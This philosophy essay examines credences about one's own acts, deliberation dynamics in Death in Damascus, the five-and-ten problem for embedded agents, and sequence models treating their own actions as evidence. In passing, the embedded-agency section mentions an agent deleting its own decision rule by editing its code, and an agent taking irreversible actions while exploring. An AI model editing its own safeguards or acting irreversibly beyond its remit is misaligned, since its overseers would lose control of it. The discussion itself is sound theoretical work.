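Levi answers that this changes the example. If she is deliberating about the ticket and the dinner together, "buy the ticket and order the soup" is a single option, and she can't doubt that choosing it would include ordering the soup. He is probably right about a choice made all at once. But that shows only that the ticket is a bad way to measure her credence, and Rabinowicz agrees that it is. Offering her the ticket can change that credence.

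Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example that doesn't involve deliberation. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight. A bet that paid him a million dollars for falling asleep would make him much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying about it. We wouldn't conclude that he has no credence about falling asleep on ordinary nights. The decision theorist James Joyce, whom Liu and Price quote, likewise says that credences about one's own acts are hard to measure but not incoherent. This reply defeats the betting argument, unless one insists that a credence is just a betting rate.

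Rabinowicz designs a bet that avoids the problem. The traveller agrees to a price for a soup ticket, and the man decides later whether she buys or sells it at that price. As she has no idea which he will choose, the agreement gives her no reason to prefer either dish. Suppose her credence in ordering soup is 0.3 and the prize is 5. At a price of 1.50, buying and selling are both worth 0 to her. She would lose 0.50 on average by buying at 2 or by selling at 1. If she judges the agreement by whichever side is worse for her, she will accept only 1.50, which reveals her credence. Rabinowicz admits that this would hardly ever work in practice. The slightest hint that she will be the buyer would give her a reason to order soup.

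Hájek also has positive reasons for believing in act credences. Someone still choosing her wine can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and very unlikely to order a shot of petrol. If her credences disappeared when she began to deliberate, it would be hard to say what evidence made her lose them. Other credences would have to disappear too. Hájek imagines a man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, who believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence he had that she would worry would also be his credence that he would choose Iraq, so he could not have the first without the second.

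### Toast today and toast tomorrow

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) answer that gaps like these are ordinary. Before lunch, Miss Marple is 75 per cent confident that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something new, and she is now thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75 per cent, but she hasn't yet arrived at another figure. Liu and Price suggest that deliberation is also a kind of updating, so we shouldn't be surprised if it leaves a gap while it lasts.

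This helps explain the gap but doesn't show that there has to be one, since Marple could keep her old figure in mind until she has a new one. Liu and Price therefore rely mainly on what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not your own mind. Similarly, if a waiter asks the traveller what she is going to have, she looks at the menu and considers what would be good to eat.

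Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He can easily answer both, the first by making a decision and the second by making a forecast. But if she asks whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order it today, he can answer the second question only by going back to the first.

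A phone in the guest's pocket could forecast his order from his previous breakfasts. Liu and Price accept this, and they don't mind if someone calls the guest and his phone an "extended agent" with an act credence. But they think the phone's forecast isn't his own, because the phone doesn't share his responsibility for what he decides.

They are right about how the guest would normally take the question. But he may also remember that he has ordered toast on six of the last seven mornings, and he doesn't have to forget this to choose. He would be wrong to rely on the record instead of choosing. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who has come into some money and says he will gamble it away. He doesn't claim that he should, only that he will, and he points out that anyone who knows him would say the same. His prediction may be excellent, but he is treating something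 he could decide as something he can only guess at.

Vavova takes a similar middle position in *Deliberation and prediction*, where she thinks deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. Like Marušić and Schwenkler's marathon runner, a smoker who wants to quit can consider her odds of failing when she plans for the difficulty, for example by not trying to quit in a stressful month, but she shouldn't treat those odds as settling the matter.

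Liu and Price think that their disagreement with Joyce is mostly about words. Ramsey treated intentions as distinct from beliefs, and thought that people come to believe they will do something because they intend to. Joyce thinks intentions are partly made up of beliefs, but he adds that someone who is deliberating may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. So both accept that deliberation produces a state that isn't constrained by prior evidence in the usual way.

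This agreement doesn't help the reductionist much. She can still call the state a credence, but she has to give it its own rule of revision, which is a large part of what the separate-state view asserts. The choice also makes a practical difference to an engineer, because the guest's record may support a forecast of 0.9 while he is leaning slightly towards cereal, and a robot that had to represent both facts would need two numbers.

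### Death in Damascus

Spohn's simpler objection is that an agent chooses the act she likes best, however likely it is, so act credences play no role in her choice. Joyce partly agrees. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), he says that beliefs about one's own acts don't help to justify those acts, but that we need them to explain what causes the acts. Rabinowicz suggests that they have a modest use in helping an agent avoid wasting time on an unattractive option she is unlikely to take anyway. A more important use comes from an old story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978.

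In the morning, the traveller must go to either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city she will visit and is waiting there, and nothing she does now can make him move. Whichever city she visits, there is a 90 per cent chance that he has predicted it correctly. Surviving is worth 10 to her and dying is worth 0, but travelling to Aleppo subtracts 1 from either value.

Let p be her credence that she will go to Damascus. Her credence that Death is there is then

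0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Causal decision theory uses this figure to evaluate both journeys, because neither of them affects where Death is. She survives in Damascus if he is in Aleppo, and in Aleppo if he is in Damascus:

EU(Damascus) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 9 − 8p

EU(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) − 1 = 8p

If she is 90 per cent confident that she will go to Damascus, Damascus is worth 1.8 to her and Aleppo 7.2. If she is 20 per cent confident, Damascus is worth 7.4 and Aleppo 1.6. Where p is her confidence that she will go to Damascus, the two are equal when 9 − 8p = 8p, so p is 0.5625 and each city is worth 4.5. She should prefer Aleppo when p is higher than that and Damascus when it is lower. When she is nearly sure of going to one city, the other is worth much more to her.

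*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) states the general formula for causal expected utility without a term for the probability of the act. As with the delivery robot and the weather, the traveller's credence about what she will do matters only as evidence, here about Death's prediction.

Someone who accepts the strong thesis can't drop p and keep all the traveller's other credences. If she is 50 per cent confident that Death is in Damascus, then 0.1 + 0.8p = 0.5, so p must be 0.5. Rabinowicz points out that the same reasoning applies to any event whose probability depends on the act. If she has no credence about where she will go, she can't have one about where Death is. Hájek notes that causal decision theory then can't assign a value to either journey.

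Evidential decision theorists can rank the two journeys without knowing how likely the traveller is to make either. If she goes to Damascus, she has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, so Damascus is worth 1. If she goes to Aleppo, her chance is the same but the journey's value is reduced by 1, so Aleppo is worth 0. On this view, she should go to Damascus. Spohn's objection is therefore much weaker against causal decision theorists than against evidential ones.

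### Changing her mind in small steps

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), the philosopher Brian Skyrms represents the traveller's indecision as a probability vector, (p, 1 − p), with one entry for each city. She deliberates by using the vector to calculate what each city is worth, shifting some probability to the better one, and calculating again.

To decide how much to shift, she compares each option with the status quo, which is the average value of the options weighted by their current probabilities. One of Skyrms's rules, adapted from the mathematician John Nash's work on games, is

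new P(X) = (k · old P(X) + gain of X) / (k + sum of all gains)

The gain of X is how much better X is than the status quo, or 0 if it isn't better. k measures caution, since a larger k makes each step smaller.

Suppose the traveller starts with p = 0.9 and k = 10. The status quo is worth 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 7.2 = 2.34. Aleppo is worth 7.2, so its gain is 4.86, while Damascus has no gain. The new probability of Aleppo is (1 + 4.86) / (10 + 4.86), or about 0.394, and p falls to 0.606. Further steps go like this:

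| Step | p | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.80 | 7.20 |
| 1 | 0.606 | 4.15 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 0.581 | 4.35 | 4.65 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 4.43 | 4.57 |
| 4 | 0.567 | 4.47 | 4.53 |

She is approaching the balance point of 0.5625. If she started at 0.2, she would approach it from below, through 0.454 and 0.501. But with k = 1 her steps are too big for her to settle there. From 0.9 she jumps to 0.15, then to 0.87, then to 0.16, and she ends up alternating between about 0.17 and 0.87 forever.

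Hájek regards models like this as strong evidence that act credences are useful, because deliberation in them consists largely of revising those credences. Skyrms also used the approach to connect decision theory with game theory. He showed that several of the equilibria game theorists study correspond to points where this kind of deliberation no longer changes the act credences.

### What the vector represents

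A reductionist would like to treat p as a forecast. The traveller would then start with a belief about where she will go and revise it until she has decided, and she would need no other kind of mental state.

But it would be a strange forecast, because the traveller can work out at the start that her credence will fall from 0.9 to about 0.56. A meteorologist who announced a 90 per cent chance of rain but expected to lower it to 56 per cent by noon should lower it immediately. Hájek appeals to a principle of this kind, called Reflection, in his argument against Levi. It requires a person's present credence to equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. It also counts against Skyrms's small steps if they are supposed to be forecasts.

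The traveller could reply that she doesn't know where her calculations will lead until she has done them. That is a fair excuse in a complicated problem, but here she could find the balance point with one line of algebra.

The size of the steps is also hard to justify by evidence, because it depends on k and the traveller may have none that favours k = 10 over k = 1. If k describes how quickly she tends to change her mind, it helps to predict how she will be leaning a minute from now, but p was supposed to be her credence about which city she will reach.

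The clearest test is a case where her record and her reasons favour different cities. Suppose that on each of her last 20 journeys she went to Damascus after concluding that the other city was better. A friend who knew this should remain very confident that she will go to Damascus, however good Aleppo looks to her now. Skyrms's rule still raises her probability of going to Aleppo, because her record affects only the probability she starts with.

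A reductionist could make p a reasonable forecast by changing the rule so that an option's gain moves p only as much as such gains have influenced the traveller in the past. But then discovering that Aleppo is better would hardly change p, so on the reductive view she could hardly decide to go there. Ruth faced the same difficulty when she wanted to stop putting her career first.

Joyce defends the revisions as Velleman would, by arguing that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. But that argument would support staying at 0.9 as much as moving to 0.606. The traveller's evidence may permit the move, but her reason for making it is that Aleppo is worth 7.2 to her and Damascus only 1.8.

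It is more natural to interpret the vector as a leaning. Rabinowicz describes Death in Damascus using both an inclination and a credence. The traveller notices that she is inclined to go to Damascus, which makes her more confident that she will go, and this makes Aleppo more attractive. Liu and Price think even Ramsey could accept such a process, with each step consisting of a tentative intention and then a belief about it.

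Skyrms uses a single vector for both, so the traveller can't be wrong about how she is leaning, although real people can be. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) argue that agents are imperfectly reliable at identifying their own credences and utilities. Suppose the traveller is evenly divided but thinks she is leaning towards Damascus with a strength of 0.9. She will calculate that Aleppo is much better and move towards it. If she had known that p should be 0.5, she would have valued Damascus at 5 and Aleppo at 4, and moved towards Damascus. To find this error, an engineer would have to record both her leaning and her estimate of it.

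The traveller's leaning seems to fall short of even a half-formed intention. At step 1 her probability of going to Damascus is 0.606, but she has no reason yet to book a room there or to stop thinking about Aleppo. Unlike Bratman's intentions, her leaning doesn't resist reconsideration, since each new calculation changes it.

### Nine slots out of sixteen

At 0.5625 neither city has any gain, so the rule leaves the vector unchanged, but the traveller still has to catch a train. Hájek reports that Frank Arntzenius, who developed Skyrms's approach further, would say she has now made a "mixed decision", which consists in having these credences at the end of rational deliberation.

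If so, she has finished deliberating without removing her uncertainty. The entropy of her vector is 0.99 bits. Phil was almost as unsure which race he would enter after he had settled on his plan, but he was waiting for a poll, whereas the traveller isn't waiting for anything.

She could spin a wheel with 16 slots, nine of them marked "Damascus". The vector would then fix the chances of her actions, which makes it a policy, and her credence of 0.5625 would be a belief about the wheel. If Death can't foresee where the wheel will stop, he can't be right 90 per cent of the time, and she is no longer in the same predicament. If he can foresee it, she will prefer the other city as soon as the wheel stops. If it stops at "Damascus", for example, she expects to go there, so p rises almost to 1, and by her causal calculation Aleppo is worth nearly 8 and Damascus barely more than 1.

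If she keeps recalculating, she won't stick to the result. Suppose she boards the train to Damascus and can change direction at any station for a fare of 1. Changing seems to be worth about 7, so she pays. Soon she is nearly certain that she will go to Aleppo, which makes Damascus look better by almost 9, so she pays to change back. Her chance of survival stays at 10 per cent throughout, provided that Death has allowed for her changes of mind. The reductionist's usual remedy is a penalty for turning back, but the penalty would have to be more than 7 to keep her on the Damascus train, and her whole life is worth only 10.

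The traveller could stop revising p once the wheel has stopped. But with p fixed at 0.5625, her credence that Death is in Damascus would be only 0.55. Once she is on the train to Damascus and isn't going to leave, that credence should be about 0.9, and other decisions, such as whether to write her will, may depend on it. She needs to keep revising p to reflect where she is going, without letting p change her choice. A stored intention to stay on the train would let her do this. A reductionist could instead add a switch that turns off further deliberation about the journey, but the switch would record that the matter is closed, and so would do much the same job as the intention.

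The traveller could instead use evidential decision theory, which recommends going to Damascus at the start and never gives her a reason to change trains. But it would also have sent the delivery robot down the exposed path, merely because turning left was a sign of dry weather.

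## An agent that can prove what it will choose

On the weak version of Levi's thesis, a traveller who is still choosing between the fish and the soup can't be certain which she will have. This may not be true of a computer program, because its code determines what it will do. If the program can read its own code, it may be able to work out its choice before it has compared its options.

*Embedded Agency* uses the five-and-ten problem to show what can go wrong with a very easy decision. A program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. It is an embedded agent, which means it is part of the world it reasons about. It has the source code of that whole world, including its own, and the rest of the code pays out whatever the program takes.

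If the program calculates expected utilities, it can't calculate one for taking the 10 once it is certain that it will take the 5. Its act credence for the 10 is then 0, so its credence in any outcome given that it takes the 10 is 0 / 0, which is undefined. This certainty is hard to avoid, because probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and what a known deterministic program will do is a matter of logic.

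### Proving its way to the 5

Suppose the program instead searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. If a long search finds no such proof, it takes the 10. This looks safe, since the 5 is worth 5 and the 10 is worth 10.

The trouble arises because, in logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So when the program doesn't take the 10, "if I take the 10, I get nothing" and "if I take the 10, I get a million" are both true.

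Let S be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The program can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. A long enough search will find it, or will first find another proof that favours the 5.
2. Either way, I will take the 5.
3. I will then get 5, so the first half of S is true. I won't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if there is a proof of S, S is true.

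So far the program has proved only a conditional. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that a reliable formal system can prove "if this sentence has a proof, then it is true" only for sentences it can also prove outright. Since the program can prove step 4, it can also prove S. If it searches for long enough, it finds a proof of S and takes the 5.

Every step is valid, and S is true. But S is true only because the program takes the 5, and the program takes the 5 only because it has proved S. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because a long search leads the program to the 5. The proof can also come from outside. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks proofs it is given, and a malicious supplier can mislead it with a valid one.

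The design does favour the 5 slightly, because the program takes the 10 by default and finding a proof can only make it take the 5. A fairer program would accept any proof about the two payoffs and take the better bill. If it tried short proofs first, it would quickly find the genuine one and take the 10. But genuine proofs get longer when the world's code is harder to follow, even if the payoffs stay the same, while spurious proofs hardly get longer. In a complicated world, the program may therefore find a spurious proof first.

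Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the problem to the program's knowledge of the order in which it searches for proofs. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies instead of single acts.) The program needs this knowledge to get from "there is a proof" to "I will find that proof before any that contradicts it", so an agent that knew less about how it reasons would be safer.

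### "Could" as not knowing yet

Levi would say that once the program can prove it will take the $5, the $10 is no longer an option for it. On the reductive view, the program has also finished deciding, since it has no uncertainty left. But the program would get $10 if it took the $10, and nothing outside its own reasoning prevents it from doing so. The better option is therefore still available, even though the program is certain it won't take it and has never evaluated it properly.

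A reductionist can reply that a program is normally uncertain what it will do until its computation ends. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from facts the agent already has. Someone who knows the definition of pi may still be unsure of its thousandth digit. On this view, "I could take the 10" means that the agent hasn't finished computing its choice.

*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, an essay that its author no longer endorses, defends this answer with a short argument. Suppose every decision-making program contained a subroutine that announced its choice in advance. Someone could write a program that runs the subroutine and then does something other than what it announced, so no such subroutine can work for every program. A reader commented that this rules out only a universal method, because it is often possible to prove what a particular program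 will do, and a program may be able to prove this about itself.

The five-and-ten program is also uncertain throughout its search, as the reductionist requires, and it still takes the 5, so staying uncertain until the end doesn't guarantee that an agent compares its options sensibly.

This uncertainty also isn't enough to give an agent options. A program that calculates the thousandth digit of pi and bets on it can't know how it will bet until it has finished calculating. If "could" just meant "doesn't know yet", this program could bet on any of ten digits, even though it never compares one bet with another.

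In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) bases "could" on search. A simple planning program starts with an initial state, a goal and a set of actions that turn one state into another. It labels a state reachable when it has found a sequence of actions that leads there. If it can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley reachable from San Jose. The actions have to be reachable from the start, or the program would have nothing to search through. For Yudkowsky, "I could get to Berkeley" means that the search has found such a route.

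The planner needs a set of candidates for this, but no credences about which it will pick. Yudkowsky says he could jump off a cliff if he wanted to, even if his brain is such that he never will. A planner could give jumping a probability of 0 and still label the bottom of the cliff reachable. Phil's trees worked much the same way, with retirement as a branch that had no probability.

Yudkowsky allows that a person can't decide without first not knowing what she will decide. He also thinks she will give an action at least a small probability while she is evaluating it. But he warns against confusing probability with reachability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" is about probability, and "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" would be a much stranger claim.

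Reachability is a better account of options than uncertainty, but it doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. Yudkowsky's planner has a rule that gives the result of each action, while the five-and-ten program has only a description of a world in which it takes one particular bill. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* starts from this difficulty. A deterministic procedure will select exactly one action, so someone has to define what "would happen" if it selected another.

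### Doing what one has proved one won't do

The best-known repair makes the program contradict any proof about what it won't do. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, sets out a version that he developed with Vladimir Nesov:

1. If you can prove that you won't take some action, take it immediately.
2. Otherwise, find a proof of what each action would pay.
3. Take the action that pays most.

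Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". Suppose the program could prove that if it takes the 10, it gets nothing. It can also prove from the rest of the code that if it takes the 10, it gets 10. Together these imply that it won't take the 10, so it could prove that too. But the first step would then make it take the 10, and its formal system would have proved something false. If the system never proves falsehoods, the program can't prove that taking the 10 pays nothing, so it finds the correct payoffs and takes the 10.

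A reductionist may like this result, because the program stays uncertain about what it will do and chooses well. It can't prove in advance that it will take the 10, because it could then prove that it won't take the 5, and the rule would make it take the 5. But the rule produces this uncertainty, and it needs a list of the program's possible actions before it can apply. The rule also treats beliefs about those actions in a way that would make no sense for other beliefs, since a program that proves it won't rain can't respond by making it rain.

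Benson-Tilsen isn't satisfied with the repair, because the agent seems to undermine its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. But he proves that the simple agents he studies need something like it. If such a program first looks for proofs that the 5 pays 5 and that the 10 pays 0, it takes the 5. It is guaranteed to choose well in every world of this kind only if it starts its search, for each action, with the highest payoff it can consider. A proof that it won't take the 10 would then also imply that taking the 10 gives the highest payoff, so the program would take it, as it would if it played chicken.

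Both results rely on an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given statement has a proof, whereas real programs find some proofs and miss others. *two issues with playing chicken with the universe* describes imaginary brain scans showing that an agent will think only of the number 5 and would have to think of 10 before choosing it. Together, these facts imply that the agent won't choose 10. An agent with an oracle would learn this and apply the rule. An agent with a limited search might miss that conclusion but still use the two facts to derive an absurd payoff for choosing 10.

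### Leaving the choice to chance

*Embedded Agency* gives two reasons why keeping the program uncertain, for instance about whether its hardware will work, often doesn't solve the problem. A program that is only 95 per cent sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95 per cent. And even when a little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, the result may be silly.

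Suppose a robot always takes the left path, which is worth 5 to it, although the right path is worth 10. It gives a probability of 0.001 to going right, only because a cosmic ray might damage its circuits and make it turn right and crash, which is worth −100. If it goes right, it is certain to be damaged, so the evidential value of going right is −100 and it goes left. If it treated the turn as an intervention, the chance of damage would stay at 0.001 and the right path would be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100, or 9.89.

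On the reductive view, this robot recognises two options because it is explicitly uncertain which way it will go. But all its uncertainty is about whether it will break down. The number 0.001 doesn't help it work out what would happen if it went right on purpose.

The robot could find out by occasionally going right at random. This is called epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter for the small probability. In the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant stresses that exploring differs from being uncertain because an exploring agent sometimes actually takes the other action. If the five-and-ten program plays 1,000 rounds and takes the $10 at random in 1 per cent of them, it will collect about ten $10 bills and have good evidence of what the $10 is worth.

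The program must not know when it is about to explore, or it may treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others. *Embedded Agency* suggests a rule that makes an agent take a different action if it becomes too sure which one it will take, a probabilistic version of playing chicken.

Exploration has two further drawbacks. An agent that tries everything will eventually try something irreversible, such as switching itself off. Also, an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a single random theft, but would never hire an agent that steals whenever stealing pays. If the agent learned about stealing only from its random thefts, it would conclude that stealing is a good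 idea.

### Putting another program in its place

As a third repair, Benson-Tilsen mentions that the program could look for proofs about candidate policies instead of proofs about itself. It would then look for a proof that a program that always takes the 10 would receive 10 in its position, and that one that always takes the 5 would receive 5. Neither result depends on what the original program will do, so no false "if" clause can distort the comparison.

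This version can know in advance that it will take the 10 and still have the correct payoff for the 5, because that payoff was never a claim about its own behavior. Hieronymi thinks that a person can be certain what she will do and still have the decision to make. Something similar holds for this simple program, which doesn't rely on uncertainty about its own act to evaluate its options.

People seem to manage something like this without effort. Demski points out that someone who knows she will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about why she would take the $5, such as that she had gone blind. These ideas do her no harm, because she still expects the $5 to be worse and takes the $10.

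The repair works only if the program can identify which part of the world is itself. Garrabrant describes a case in which two identical programs each face the two bills, and both get nothing unless they make the same choice. If each program replaces only itself in the calculation and still predicts that its twin will take the 5, taking the 10 seems to pay 0. Each therefore takes the 5, and both predictions come true. If each had replaced both programs at once, it would have found that taking the 10 pays 10. Benson-Tilsen keeps to proofs about the agent's own action because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logic.

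A reductionist can fairly say that an agent's views about the payoffs of candidate programs are also beliefs. But these beliefs are about what depends on the agent's output, not about which output it will produce. The five-and-ten problem therefore counts strongly against the claim that options are only uncertainty about one's own act. It gives much less support to a separate state of intention, because a program that takes its bill immediately doesn't need to store a decision.

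### Jane at the creek

The candidates for a program that can output only "5" or "10" are easy to list. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, describes a harder case. Jane, a hiker, comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream or turn back. The water is mid-thigh deep and fast, and although she is strong enough to get across, she seriously doubts that she can.

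Suppose that getting across here is worth 10 to her, taking the detour upstream 7, turning back 4, and being swept away −20. If "ford the creek" is one of her options, its expected utility is 10, because fording the creek means getting across it. This calculation leaves out her main worry, which is that she will wade in and be swept away. If she thinks she has an even chance of getting across, the expected utility of wading in is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, and she should go upstream.

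If an agent's options are whatever she believes she can do, fording the creek is not an option for Jane. But another hiker might wrongly believe that she could ford it, and it would be odd to say that she ought to do something impossible. Hedden compares two hikers with exactly the same beliefs and desires, only one of whom can cross. If options were instead limited to what a person knows she can do, the two hikers would have different options, and neither could tell which options were hers.

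Hedden concludes that options are decisions. Jane can *decide* to ford the creek, and the value of that decision reflects the chance that she will be swept away. Hedden argues that on any attractive theory, which decisions a person can make depends only on her beliefs and desires. For example, Michael Bratman holds that people can decide to do anything unless they believe the decision would be ineffective.

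This is a problem for the reductive view. If deciding to ford the creek were coming to believe that she will get across, Jane would be considering whether to adopt a belief that she thinks has only an even chance of being true. But she can consider the decision without considering that belief.

David Lewis defined an agent's options as the most detailed propositions that the agent can make true at will, provided that together they cover every possibility without overlapping. Hedden thinks that fording the creek is an option for Jane under this definition, but Schwarz disagrees in *What are our options? (again)*. To ford the creek, Jane must try and must be strong enough. Because the options must cover every possibility, the possibilities in which she isn't strong enough would have to belong to her other options, but she can't make herself too weak at will. Schwarz concludes that Lewis's definition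 leaves people with no options in many situations.

### Options that describe nothing

Schwarz thinks Hedden is broadly right, but doubts that ordinary descriptions of decisions can identify an agent's options. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a marksman aiming at a distant target adjusts his posture to the wind and to the quirks of his rifle, and in effect chooses among thousands of settings of his joints. "I decide to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish between these settings. "I decide to set my joints in exactly this way" does, but the marksman doesn't know which setting he is choosing. If someone offered him a prize for choosing one particular setting, he could fail to win it without being irrational.

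An option therefore has to meet two conflicting demands. It must be unspecific enough to leave open everything the agent is unsure about, but specific enough to distinguish each thing she can do from all the others. Treating options as decisions rather than outward actions doesn't remove the conflict, because Jane could be mistaken about what she has decided, or about whether she has the willpower to decide it.

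Jeffrey proposed that a person chooses a set of probabilities. On this view, Jane's option at the creek is to get across with probability 0.5 and be swept away with probability 0.5. Schwarz thinks there is something deeply right about this, but it doesn't explain how Jane knows that this gamble is available. If she hears that the water is falling, the probabilities should change, so they can't be a fixed part of her.

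Schwarz solves this by treating people like his robot, whose probability function has a special element for each motor command. He calls these elements "virtual" propositions, and they work like tags. One tag, W, goes with the state that normally makes Jane wade in, but W doesn't mean "I wade in" or "I decide to wade in". Her probability of getting across given W might rise from 0.5 to 0.8 after a few successful crossings. The marksman can have thousands of tags without being able to describe any of the settings they go with.

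When Jane chooses, she becomes certain of W. Philosophers worried that Ruth had no evidence for her new belief that she would speak at the conference. Jane's certainty about W needs no evidence, because it doesn't represent the world as being one way or another. Her belief that she may well be swept away is about the world, and it still rests on evidence.

Schwarz admits that some cases don't fit. A demon might watch Jane's brain and strike her down whenever she is about to choose W. She would then have a tag for something she couldn't choose. The possibility of such a demon counts against Hedden's claim that which decisions a person can make depends only on her beliefs and desires. But both philosophers set such cases aside, and Schwarz restricts his theory to agents with full control over their decisions.

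Tags would help the five-and-ten program, but they wouldn't be enough. Because tags are logically independent of ordinary propositions, a program with one tag for each bill can't use its source code to prove that it won't choose the tag for the 10. But if it is already certain, from its code, that it will end up taking the 5, it stays certain after conditioning on the tag for the 10, just as conditioning couldn't bring back retirement in Phil's table. It will then conclude that choosing the 10 would get it the 5. To avoid this, it has to keep its rule for what each tag leads to separate from its forecast of what it will do, and use only the rule when it compares the bills.

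## A sequence model that takes its own actions as evidence

A sequence model learns from recorded sequences to predict what comes next. Language models are the most familiar kind. An engineer can turn one into an agent by having it predict the next action in a sequence and then carry out the action it predicts. This is about as close as anyone has come to building what the reductive view describes. The agent has no store of intentions, and its act credence for each move is also the probability that it will make that move. The two can't differ the way they did in the robot with the reset random number generator.

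*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that such an agent can draw absurd conclusions from its own behavior, even if it predicts the recordings perfectly.

### The prize and the frog

The smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either. The recordings are of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. They show which box he opened and what he found, but not what he knew.

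A model trained on the expert's demonstrations learns that he opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Both are true, and they are enough for a model that only observes him.

Now the model takes the expert's place. It gives each box a probability of 0.5, so it picks one at random, say box 1. It then adds this pick to the sequence and predicts what is in the box. By Bayes' theorem,

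P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = P(opens 1 | prize in 1) × P(prize in 1) / P(opens 1) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. It would have done the same if it had picked box 2. But it picked with no information about where the prize was, so its actual chance of finding it is one half.

The model went wrong by conditioning on its own pick, which means treating the pick as evidence about whatever normally causes such picks. In the recordings, the prize's location affects which box the expert opens, and both the location and the box he opens affect what he finds. Because the location affects the expert's choice, an observer can infer the location from the choice.

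Intervening on the pick means cutting that link and leaving the other two alone. The usual notation is do(opens 1). Once the link is gone, the probability of opening box 1 is some number q wherever the prize is, so

P(prize in 1 | do(opens 1)) = q × 0.5 / (q × 0.5 + q × 0.5) = 0.5

The q cancels, so the model learns nothing about the boxes from its pick. It can still learn from what happens next, because the link from the open box to its contents is intact. If a frog jumps out of box 1, the prize must be in box 2.

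To cut the right link, the model has to know which way each link runs. Suppose the expert had picked a box at random and a host had then put the prize in it. The recordings would look the same, but a model that opened box 1 would be right to expect the prize, provided the host was still there. Ortega and colleagues stress that the correct inference depends on the causal structure. In this example, no number of recordings could reveal that structure.

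The model's forecast of its own pick was accurate, since it gave each box 0.5 and picked each half the time. So an agent can be explicitly uncertain about its options, have accurate credences about its own acts and still misjudge what its action will bring. But the reductionist can reply, with good reason, that the model has a false belief about *why* it picked box 1. An engineer could add a label that records who chose the box, and train the model to treat its own picks as unrelated to where the prize is. Ordinary conditioning on the pick and the label would then give 0.5. The agent that cancelled its trip to Paris avoided a similar mistake by accounting for the meeting that kept it at home.

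The example therefore seems to require a mark on self-caused events, but that mark can be a belief and doesn't require a store of intentions. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol and its self-produced version as entirely different symbols, so a history of three yes-or-no events has 4³ = 64 possible forms instead of 8.

They also point out that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, designers usually avoid the problem by leaving the agent out of the probability model and using its action only to select which distribution applies. The five-and-ten program needed a similar separation. A designer who puts actions and events in a single table must separate them some other way.

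### A failure that raises confidence

The mistake gets worse when an agent acts repeatedly. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a slot machine has five levers. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert in the recordings pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

Suppose the model doesn't know which lever is best, pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best one, so conditioning on the pull multiplies the odds that lever 3 is best by 6. The best lever is only a third as likely as the others to pay nothing, so the loss divides those odds by 3. Overall, the odds double from 1:4 to 1:2, and the model's credence that lever 3 is best rises from 0.2 to 0.33 even though it lost. If the model had treated its pull as an intervention, it would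 have updated only on the missing payout, and its credence would have fallen to about 0.08.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. In one conditioning run, the model pulled lever 3 nineteen times, although it paid out only five times. In another it mostly pulled lever 2, and in the third it found lever 1, the best one. In all three intervening runs, the model settled on lever 1, pulling it in eight or nine of the last ten rounds. Three runs would be weak evidence on their own, but the arithmetic explains the results.

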